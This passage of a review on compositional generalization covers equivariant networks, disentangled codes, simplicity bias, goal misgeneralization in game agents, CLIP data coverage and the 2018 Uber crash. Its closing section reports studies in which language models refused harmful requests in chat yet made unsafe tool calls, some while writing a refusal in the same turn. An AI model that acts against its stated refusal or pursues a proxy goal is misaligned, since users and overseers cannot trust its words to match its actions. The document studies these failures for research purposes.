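| MPI3D | larger equivariant | 99.9 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 10.5 |

Networks designed for rotation do worst on dSprites, even though rotation is one of its factors. They do badly even on the random split, so the problem there isn't generalization to unseen combinations. Schott and colleagues traced the error to the horizontal and vertical positions and suspect that convolutions are poor at passing on location. Convolutions can't be the whole explanation, because the plain CNN also uses them and scored 100.0 on the random split once the ambiguous rotations were removed, compared with 53.0 and 43.9 for the equivariant networks.

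The built-in symmetry may be the cause. Turning a whole dSprites image clockwise by 90 degrees moves a square from the top left to the top right, producing another dSprites image with a different correct answer. If the later layers discard the direction of the rotation, the network gives the same output for both images, and its best prediction for position is the centre. A network that was perfect on shape and size but predicted the average for orientation and both positions would score 40 if the five factors count equally, compared with the 53.6 and 33.7 that the two networks scored.

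This explanation also fits the other datasets. Scenes in 3D Shapes and MPI3D are always upright, so no image is a rotated copy of another, and a network can ignore such rotations without losing information. Both equivariant networks scored 100.0 on the random split of 3D Shapes. However, the benchmark did not test the explanation directly.

On the composition test for MPI3D, only the pretrained DenseNet did better than the larger equivariant network. On the simplified renderings of the same scenes, the larger network had the best composition score of all 17 methods, 47.6. Its extra feature maps probably matter more than its symmetry. The smaller network has the same symmetry but did worse than the CNN, and the larger one also had the best interpolation and extrapolation scores on CelebGlow, where the factors are smiling, blondness and age. Sensitivity to rotation might still help with composition,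 since the hidden combinations are pairs of arm-joint positions.

Neither network comes close to the perfect extrapolation shown in the proof. One reason is that the proof requires the whole function to be equivariant. In a typical CNN, the fully connected layers after the convolutions are not equivariant, so they are not guaranteed to output the correct position for an object placed where none appeared in training.

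### Factors as points on circles

Another approach builds the symmetry into the internal code instead of the layers. *Linear symmetry-based disentanglement* (LSBD) gives each factor its own part of the code and represents a change in the factor as a matrix acting on that part. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) introduced LSBD-VAE, a variational autoencoder in which each factor is a point on a circle and changing the factor rotates the point. The rule *T*′ is therefore fixed in advance, but the encoder and decoder are ordinary networks that have to learn to follow it. During training, the model receives the transformations that connect the images in a batch.

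In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations*, Tonnaer tested the model on dSprites and 3D Shapes, with hold-outs based on those of Montero and colleagues. Size and position don't wrap around, so Tonnaer spread their values over nine tenths of a circle, leaving a gap between the highest and the lowest. Tonnaer spaced the shapes evenly around their own circle.

LSBD-VAE had no advantage over six ordinary variational autoencoders on either dataset. All the models did best when only a small group of combinations was missing, did worse when a whole range was missing, and failed at extrapolation. Tonnaer also used two simpler datasets, Square and Arrow, each with two cyclic factors. LSBD-VAE did somewhat better than the others on Square, but mostly worse on Arrow, where an arrow varies in orientation and hue. The Arrow result is surprising because a circle describes both factors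 exactly.

Scoring by pixel error is part of the reason. Given an unseen arrow, an ordinary model called DIP-VAE drew a dark, blotchy picture with roughly the right orientation and hue. LSBD-VAE drew a clear arrow but gave it the wrong combination of factors, one it had seen in training. The blotchy picture had the lower pixel error. Montero and colleagues saw the same contrast in 2021, when entangled models produced blobs and disentangled models produced sharp but incorrect images. The ordinary models also had more room in their codes, which Tonnaer suspects helped them more than the strict structure helped LSBD-VAE.

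The encoder did better than these pictures suggest. Tonnaer hid progressively larger parts of the Arrow grid, in seven levels. Up to the middle level, the encoder placed unseen combinations almost at the correct positions on the circles. When more was hidden, their codes began to overlap with those of familiar arrows, and the decoder's arrows became distorted. Tonnaer did not measure this for dSprites or 3D Shapes, because some of their factors don't correspond clearly to a symmetry. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 2022 finding that encoders misplace squares on the right.

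Fixing *T*′ in advance does not guarantee equivariance, because training checks the equation *f*(*Tx*) = *T*′*f*(*x*) only on training images. An ordinary encoder that satisfies it on those images can still violate it on others. A shift-equivariant convolution satisfies it for every image, including unseen ones.

### Learning to change one factor at a time

Zhang and colleagues learn to transform the images themselves. For each factor, they train a network that takes an image and changes only that factor, for example by moving a heart one step to the right. Applying these networks repeatedly to the training images creates images of the missing combinations, and an ordinary predictor can then train on them.

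Two extra losses keep the changes consistent. One requires that, for example, five single steps to the right give the same image as one change of five steps. The other requires that changes to different factors, such as moving a square and turning it into a heart, give the same result in either order. A third loss requires the predictor's outputs to change by the right amount for the altered factor and stay the same for the others.

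Zhang and colleagues chose their training images by starting from a random image and changing one factor at a time through all its values. On 3D Shapes, ten such paths gave at most 570 images, or about 0.1 per cent of the dataset. For this dataset, they show example images but no accuracy scores. Their method changed only the floor colour, while CycleGAN, a standard method for translating between two kinds of image, also changed the colours of walls and objects.

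With dSprites restricted to rotations of up to 90 degrees, the ten paths gave 830 of the 184,320 images, about 0.5 per cent. The table shows the error for each factor, and its last three columns give the mean squared error multiplied by 100.

| Training method | Shape, % wrong | Size | Orientation | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.84 | 3.76 | 13.13 | 1.97 |
| MixStyle (mixes the styles of images) | 59.92 | 6.73 | 13.04 | 0.20 |
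| Learned changes, without the two consistency losses | 14.36 | 1.30 | 2.09 | 0.04 |
| Learned changes, with them | 4.55 | 0.59 | 2.01 | 0.02 |

This is a large improvement for so few images, although the ordinary predictor was a weak baseline, a small fully connected network that did barely better than guessing among three shapes. The paths also include every value of every factor, so the test covers new combinations of values but not new values. The learned changes of size and orientation sometimes distorted the shape, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that any single network design can learn every kind of change.

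They also trained on handwritten digits in five colours. One training set contained every digit in red and a zero in each of the other colours, for a total of 14 of the 50 combinations. That is the smallest connected set for such a grid, so an additive code would allow perfect composition. Ordinary training scored 56.7 per cent on the other 36 combinations, and the learned changes scored 97.6 per cent. Methods that train a network to ignore colour scored at most 82.3 per cent. MixStyle scored 97.1 per cent, but mixing styles happens to alter colours, which is what this task needs. With 45 of the 50 combinations in training, ordinary training scored 98.6 per cent and the special methods gave no further improvement.

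Other models learn transformations inside an autoencoder. *Homomorphism Autoencoder* (2022) learns how a set of actions changes its internal code by observing their effects, without being told which group the actions form. It can then predict the result of a sequence of actions. *MAGANet* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2023) responds to the evidence that disentangled codes don't ensure composition. It simulates a group action to find the transformation from one image to another, rather than finding a code for each image. It was tested on the element and range versions of recombination, but not on extrapolation.

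### Whether a learned symmetry extends to unseen values

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, investigated whether ordinary networks can learn a symmetry from some objects and apply it to another object in an orientation missing from its training examples. They rotated handwritten digits to eight angles and trained on 79 of the 80 combinations of digit and angle, leaving out one, such as an upright 5. The training set still included every other digit upright and the 5 at the other seven angles.

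A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer all did considerably worse on the missing combination than on new images of familiar ones. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but using more angles did, and with enough angles the networks succeeded.

Perin and Deny explain this with kernel models, which match infinitely wide networks. When a dataset contains every rotation of a digit, the similarity of two copies depends only on the angle between them. This regularity let them reduce the prediction error to a fairly simple formula, which shows that generalization succeeds when the classes are far enough apart and the rotated copies of each digit are close enough together. So the network recognises the upright 5 if it looks enough like a 5 at the neighbouring angles. It doesn't learn from the other nine digits that rotation leaves a digit's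 identity unchanged. The same theory correctly predicts success when the network has the right symmetry built in.

This is evidence against the idea that more varied data will teach a standard network the symmetry itself. But the theory describes infinitely wide networks, and the experiments used one simple dataset. Networks pretrained on huge collections of images may have so many close neighbours in their training data that it rarely matters in practice whether they have learned the symmetry.

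Jeong, Jung and Kim (2026), in *Symmetric Space Learning for Combinatorial Generalization*, similarly argue that symmetry-based models fail to extend symmetries learned from observed data to new data. They propose giving the internal code the geometry of a *symmetric space*, a kind of curved space whose structure constrains how a transformation continues beyond the region where the model learned it.

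In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) report the clearest success so far, on a deliberately simple task. They placed blue handwritten digits on random checkerboards and trained on five of ten rotations or five of 14 shifts. A linear encoder turns the image into a code of 70 numbers, and a matrix φ represents one step of rotation or shift. If the digit has been transformed by *k* steps, the model applies φ⁻ᵏ to the code before classifying it, which should give the code of the untransformed digit. At test time, the model tries every *k* and chooses the one whose result is closest to a stored example.

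The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly. Zero is in the middle of the training range, and the other value in each pair is as far from zero as possible.

| Transformation | No matrix | Fixed matrix | Learned matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical shift, 0 pixels | 83.3 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| Vertical shift, 14 pixels | 16.7 | 93.7 | 91.4 |
| Horizontal shift, 0 pixels | 89.5 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
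| Horizontal shift, 14 pixels | 28.3 | 89.6 | 71.7 |
| Rotation, 0 degrees | 77.3 | 86.8 | 85.4 |
| Rotation, 180 degrees | 25.6 | 86.6 | 86.7 |

The learned matrix usually extrapolated almost as well as the fixed one, but on horizontal shifts its accuracy fell by 20 points. Even when the model received the true shift, accuracy fell from 95.6 to 83.7 per cent, so the learned transformation itself was less accurate outside the training range.

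The method also correctly classified most digits shifted both horizontally and vertically after training only on digits shifted in one direction or the other, though here the model was given the shifts. Each transformation has its own matrix, so adding a second direction requires 28 kinds of training shift instead of 196.

Several features make the task easier. Digits that leave one side of the image reappear on the other, so the shifts form an exact group. The encoder is linear, so if the equivariance equation holds for a varied enough set of images, it also holds for every weighted sum of them, which is not true of a deep network. Training also penalized the learned matrix unless applying it 70 times restored the original code. Dinh and Deny say they did not need to tailor this number to the task, but 70 is a multiple of both 10 and 14, so the correct matrices satisfy the condition exactly.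 If the number had been 64, the penalty would have conflicted with the correct matrices.

Dinh and Deny acknowledge that there is no theory yet of how reliably such a matrix stays equivariant outside the training range, and that nobody has shown that the approach works on unfamiliar transformations in large, complex datasets. It is also unclear how many layers an encoder would need for a three-dimensional rotation to act on its code as a simple matrix.

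## Game agents that learned the wrong goal from features that always occurred together

A symmetry built into a model extends a rule to new combinations if the designers know which rule they want. Sometimes the training data fit more than one rule. For example, if every square in training is red with label 1, every ellipse is green with label 2, and every heart is blue with label 3, the label could depend on shape or color.

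| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | label 1 | hidden | hidden |
| Ellipse | hidden | label 2 | hidden |
| Heart | hidden | hidden | label 3 |

Only the diagonal of this grid appears in training, so the labels could refer to either colour or shape, as with the earlier digits that each came in a single colour. A network that answers by colour labels a red heart 1, while one that answers by shape labels it 3. Testing the network on the six cells left out of training therefore shows which factor it uses.

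### Why colour usually wins

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran this test on dSprites figures with added colours. Colour, size, shape and orientation each had three classes and always changed together in training, so the training data covered three of the 81 combinations. The team then scored each network on all 81, once per factor, counting an answer as correct if it matched that factor's class. A network that uses only colour scores 100 per cent for colour and 33.3 per cent for each other factor, because any two factors have matching classes in a third of the combinations.

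A fully connected network and a transformer scored almost exactly that. A small ResNet also relied mainly on colour, but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The results varied little over ten runs. When the team removed colour from the set, size became the dominant factor. On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender and on gender more than age, though no factor dominated as colour had.

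Scimeca and colleagues attribute this order to how simple each factor is to compute. For each factor, they trained ResNets of different widths and recorded the smallest one that could learn the factor's labels almost perfectly. They also took a network that relied on one factor, shifted its weights and trained it again. The last column of the table ranks the factors by how far the weights could move before the network switched to a different factor.

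| Factor | Parameters needed | Rank in the ResNet's preference | Rank by size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The theory behind this concerns the probability *p*(*f*) that randomly chosen weights make a network compute the function *f*. It is at most roughly

2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*),

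where K(*f*) is the length of the shortest description of *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants, with *a* positive. Complicated functions are therefore rare among all possible settings of the weights, and training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. The parameter counts are only a stand-in for K, which nobody can compute exactly. Size and shape also swap places between the last two columns, so the measurements fit the theory only loosely.

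The order seems to depend partly on the network, although the team concludes that it depends only on the factors. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used images of a handwritten digit next to a small photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. A network with ordinary ReLU units relied entirely on the digit and predicted the label from the photograph no better than chance. An activation function tuned for photographs made the network rely more on the photograph.

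More images of the same three combinations probably wouldn't help. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat training as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data it leaves unexplained. They predict that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once it has enough data for the better predictions to shorten the description by more than the longer rule adds. On a diagonal grid, colour already predicts every label, so by this account the network would never switch to shape.

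### A coin at the end of every level

The same ambiguity can arise in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the hazards, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for.

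Every training level has a coin at the end and none anywhere else. Coins and locations other than the end both occur in training, but never together, so a coin in the middle of a level is a held-out combination of factors.

An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by making the coin invisible. Their agents missed visible coins slightly less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have had a small influence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found almost no difference between visible and invisible coins.

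It is also unclear what the agents were pursuing instead. Each had an "actor" that picks the moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. If the actor's goal had also been to reach the wall, it should have stopped there. But when the team made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall".

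### A yellow gem or a red line

In a second game from the same paper, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line.

| | Line | Gem |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | training | test |
| Red | test | untested |

The agent went to the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. The objects were placed at random, so location can't explain this choice. But the agent was trained on only one combination of colour and shape, so "red" and "gem" are new values for the goal object. Unlike the moved coin, neither test object is a held-out combination of familiar values.

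Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made the line vanish in about half of 100 sampled levels and the gem in only about a fifth. When the agent can't see the red line, its behaviour isn't evidence that it prefers colour to shape.

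They built a simpler maze, five squares wide, where both objects were always the same pure colours and the shapes stayed visible. Training one agent took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. In the main experiment, 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Each agent then played the same 1,000 test levels. A trained agent reached an object in about four steps on average and a random agent in 96, so long episodes indicate lost skill. Agents heading for one object stepped on another by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so a rate of 80 per cent counted as a full preference.

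Most of the 100 agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by the three colour channels in which the agent receives the picture. The table shows how the objects appear in the two channels that make up yellow.

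| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | bright | bright |
| Yellow gem | bright | bright |
| Red line | bright | dark |
| Green line | dark | bright |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and which one it uses seems to be a matter of chance. On a black background, an agent that relies on the red channel can't see a green line, so it goes to the gem. When given a choice between a red line and a green line on black, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between those two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variance in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

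The channels can't fully explain the agents' choices, though. To an agent that relies on the green channel, the green line and the yellow gem are equally bright, so if it consistently picks the line, it must be responding to the shape or to the number of lit pixels. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about both colour and shape.

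A hundred agents learned to find a red line on a black background, which is visible only in the red channel, and then had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line looks exactly like the training goal in the red channel, yet the agents split about evenly between the two objects. This split remains unexplained, though the green in the yellow line may have led some agents to avoid it. The same agents seemed to avoid green lines in other tests, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have mistaken those lines for walls.

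Rare behaviour can also depend on the random seed. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A team that trained one agent, or even ten, would almost certainly miss such a case.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to find objects in three colours and four shapes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Each colour uses at most one channel, so these agents could not choose between channels as agents could with yellow. Each object also fills a 16 by 16 pixel square, while a visible line or gem in the original maze could be as small as one pixel. Shape plausibly counts for more when there are enough pixels to show it. However, most agents in the simplified maze of Ramanauskas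 and Şimşek could see shapes well and still chose the yellow gem over the red line. Brown and Young trained only one agent per setting, which is a weakness because results can vary a lot between seeds.

Most of their agents learned two goals in succession, and features of the first still influenced their choices after training on the second. The choices were fairly orderly, even between objects that had never appeared in training. The team scored the objects for each agent using its choices in some of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90 per cent of the other pairs.

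### Losing a skill and changing a goal

Shah and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of failure with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow an expert that visited them in that order. When the team turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the partner skilfully and collected one penalty after another, so it scored much lower than if it had got stuck.

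Under their definition, a system shows goal misgeneralization if, in the new situation, it is capable of the intended task but its behaviour does not achieve it, and that behaviour fits some other goal that also fitted in training. A system counts as capable if a little further training or prompting would make it do the task well. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent earns little reward and that its path looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed set of reactions.

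The two definitions can classify the same CoinRun agent differently. Suppose its network has never learned to represent coins away from the wall. The agent still runs skilfully to the end, so it meets Langosco and colleagues' definition. But if it would need long retraining to notice such a coin, Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability. The agents that did collect moved coins had encountered some during their original training, so their success doesn't show whether the other agents could have learned to do so quickly.

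Image models, like agents, can either lose a capability or keep it and learn the wrong goal. The encoders that Montero and colleagues tested in 2022 had lost a capability, because they encoded squares on the right as some other shape. An agent that relied on such an encoder could not find those squares, whatever its goal was. By contrast, a classifier that answers by colour on the diagonal grid still reads colour correctly in every new combination. Shah and colleagues count similar cases as goal misgeneralization, such as a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture.

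An experiment on image classifiers can therefore help to predict an agent's goal only if three conditions hold. The agent's training must leave open, or nearly open, which of the two features the agent will follow. Its network must also represent both features correctly in the new combination, which researchers could check by training a simple readout on the network's internal activations. If the readout fails, the agent's behaviour may reflect poor perception, and the many experiments on misread combinations are the relevant ones. The images and the network should also be similar in both experiments, since object size, colour channels and activation functions can all change which feature a network relies on.

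Even then, a classifier can only help predict which visual feature an agent will follow. A ranking of colour and shape could not have predicted that an agent would learn to "move right", because that is a pattern of action. Agents learn some substitute goals because they come up more often than the reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

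### How many levels must separate the two features

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of every level, and their agents learned to collect coins anywhere. The second result is more surprising because most of the test positions lay outside the training range. Perhaps the variation was enough to make "move right" unreliable, and a coin looks much the same wherever it is.

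Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents later went to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and these agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why including a few levels with the cheese away from the corner may not teach an agent to seek the cheese. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels has the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner gets the best possible return on the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible, or 0.01 if α is 1 per cent.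 If training stops once the agent's average return is within ε of the best possible, it can produce this agent whenever α ≤ ε.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, which for each level is

the best achievable return − the agent's return.

An agent that heads for the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. A method that keeps selecting high-regret levels will therefore train it increasingly on the levels where it fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the worst levels are available for training, that the method can find them, and that the reward is correct on them.

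Across three small grid games, ordinary training on random levels needed about 10 per cent of the levels to be informative in two of them and about 1 per cent in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1 per cent of levels were informative. The strongest of these methods, which also edits existing levels to make new ones, worked in all three games with as few as one informative level in 100,000.

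That version used the exact best achievable return, which is rarely known outside such small games. A more realistic version used the agent's highest return so far on each level. In the game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training because agents seldom got a high return by chance on the levels with few chests, so the method underestimated their regret there. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also finds current estimates of regret inadequate for identifying the hardest levels, and reports better performance with a new estimate.

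If the two features occur together in every training level, choosing among the levels can't help. The editing method still prevented the failure in that case, but only when its edits could create levels with the cheese away from the corner. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another approach, in which an agent kept learning without rewards in levels with moved coins and went on to pursue the coin. Both approaches need levels where one feature appears without the other.

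## Novel combinations met by deployed systems

Researchers can list every combination in a synthetic dataset, but nobody can do this for the streets a car drives on or the requests that people send to a language model. Applying the experimental results to deployed systems takes an argument with four premises:

1. Deployed systems meet combinations that are absent from their training data.
2. Their training data cover the possible combinations thinly.
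3. Thin coverage leads to internal codes that do not recombine properly.
4. The resulting errors matter in practice.

The claim about internal codes is the most doubtful, because large models recombine some kinds of feature well.

### New combinations in ordinary photographs

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) measures how often CLIP models meet new combinations of objects. The researchers took 945 nouns from the captions of two standard photograph collections and searched for them in each model's training data. A test example counted as new if the training data contained each of its objects but never all of them together. When the task was to find the photograph matching a caption, 17 to 44 per cent of the examples were new, depending on the training data. The share generally fell as the training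 set grew.

When the task was to find the caption for a photograph, the figure was 89 to 98 per cent, which is probably too high. The team counted an object in a training image only if the caption named it and tagging software also found it. A photograph of a dog beside a lamp, captioned "my dog", would not count as showing a lamp. A photograph with eight objects can also count as a new combination even if every pair of them is common. The lower range is more informative, and it still suggests that new combinations are routine.

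### Gaps in web data

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* includes a grid showing which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Most cells in the grid are empty. "Tiny seat" and "melted apple" are among the paper's examples of plausible combinations that rarely or never occur.

Single concepts also vary widely in frequency. According to *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025), the average colour appears in 2.16 per cent of LAION-400M captions and the average object in 1.63 per cent. The average photo-editing effect appears in 0.0118 per cent and the average stereotype in 0.0003 per cent. The table shows how many captions would mention two such concepts if they occurred independently.

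| Pair of average concepts | Expected captions out of 400 million |
|---|---|
| Object and colour | 141,000 |
| Object and editing effect | 770 |
| Object and stereotype | 20 |
| Editing effect and stereotype | 0.1 |

Empty cells can make the coverage look worse than it is, though. Some describe things that hardly exist, such as a liquid bed, so a deployed system is unlikely to meet them. Others can be empty even though many training images belong in them, because people rarely mention the obvious in captions, such as that a banana is yellow.

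Sparse coverage of the possible combinations may also be enough. Common nouns probably occur with dozens of adjectives each, whereas a perfectly additive code needs each value to appear with only two partners, as long as the pairings form a connected arrangement. The missing combinations therefore matter only if networks fail to learn such a code from this kind of data.

### Whether large models recombine anyway

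The networks that needed very high coverage in the controlled experiments were small and trained from scratch. A large model might learn more from web data, and the pretrained encoders performed better on factor grids, though not perfectly.

Using only two factors may also have made the results too pessimistic. In later synthetic experiments, Uselis and colleagues found that additive codes emerged more clearly as the number of factors grew, although *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* had predicted that more factors would make the problem harder.

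The same CLIP study provides the best evidence against the third premise. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right photograph was among the model's top ten choices. The model was about as accurate on new combinations of objects as on familiar ones. When it had to find captions instead, its accuracy was slightly lower on new combinations but still high. The result held for several network designs and for training sets of about 3 million to 400 million images.

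Accuracy depended instead on how often each object occurred in training. The team averaged the frequencies *f* of an example's *n* objects with the geometric mean,

(*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *fₙ*)^(1/*n*).

If one object appears in a million training images and another in 100, the geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000, while the ordinary average is 500,050. A rare object therefore lowers the geometric mean sharply. This measure predicted accuracy even for new combinations, which suggests that unfamiliar objects were a bigger obstacle than unfamiliar pairings.

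However, this task mainly tests whether a model can tell which objects are present. A simple search engine could find all the photographs with dogs, then keep those that also contain bicycles, without knowing which object is red. That information can be lost when a model adds up object codes. Wiedemer and colleagues caution that performance may be less predictable when several objects each have their own attributes. Their result is strong evidence that CLIP handles new sets of objects, but much weaker evidence about new combinations of properties within an object.

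Real scenes also fit poorly into a grid. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of concepts can't capture which attribute belongs to which object or how objects are arranged. Their example is a cat on a person and a person on a cat. A grid that records only which objects are present puts both pictures in the same cell, although the second is much rarer. Counting empty cells can therefore underestimate the number of new situations as well as overestimate it.

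### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The crash looks like a failure to handle a new combination of familiar things (people, bicycles and roads), but the findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) point at least as much to rules that the designers had left out.

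The car's software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", then predicted its path from its earlier positions and a goal set by its class. For an object classified as a vehicle, for example, the goal was normally to drive along its lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

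| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
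| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its design suppressed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The design also ruled out hard braking when it could only soften a collision, not prevent it, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB found that the software's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew about such crossings, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators reported occasionally seeing people cross at that spot or elsewhere between crosswalks. The rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions was a separate design flaw. Those positions would probably have shown that she was moving across the lanes, however the software classified her.

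The reason the classification kept changing is harder to determine. One passage in the NTSB report attributes the changes partly to the lack of a crosswalk, which would suggest that the classifier used crosswalks as a shortcut for recognizing pedestrians. But the report also says the software could predict a path across the road, even away from a crosswalk, for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. The bicycle may have caused the changes. To establish a failure of composition, investigators would need to know which combinations were in the training data and test the classifier with the bicycle and the location changed separately.

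According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later ran the crash data through newer software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The newer software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, but it also contained other changes, so the simulation can't isolate the cause.

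The crash also shows that the consequences of a perception error depend on other safeguards, which can make the error harmless. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety practices as a contributing factor. The operator had been looking at a phone. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

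### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

Language models that can use tools raise a similar problem. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Beyond Text* that safety training and testing concentrate on what models write. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in chat may not refuse them when it can act on them.

The study tested five models on 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and versions that let the model call tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. A program checked the calls against 20 forbidden actions. The last three columns of the table count only requests that the model refused in chat, and show the percentage that led to an unsafe call under ordinary tool prompts.

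| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Unsafe with tools, overall (%) | With neutral instructions (%) | With a safety reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 63 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 25 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 13 | 25 | 3 |
| Command-R-7B | 67 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Command-R called a tool for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figures do not mean that it chose its actions well. Safety reminders helped all five models, though they hardly helped Mistral.

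Some of the gap may come from wording, because the tool versions named specific tools and the chat versions did not. The models are also small or old by current standards. Without their training data, nobody can tell whether the combination of harmful requests and tools was held out of training.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment. It trained models further on written refusals alone, with no tool calls, then tested them on 296 different harmful behaviours. In three pairings of a model with a training recipe, the refusals partly carried over to tool use without disrupting harmless requests. The same recipe made another model produce repeated fragments of tool calls, and made two others stop using tools even for harmless requests. This was a pilot with one run per setting, but it shows that refusals can transfer to tool use, though they don't always.

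Before any such training, 33.6 per cent of the models' harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. *Before Retrieval Begins* notes that Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) had found the same mismatch between words and actions in frontier models. In chat, learning to write a refusal produces the same behaviour as learning to withhold help. Perhaps chat training taught the models only the first, much as some game agents learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

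Tool use is only one change of setting. Testing whether refusals carry over to another language or a much longer task would require a separate matched comparison for each.

### What developers can test

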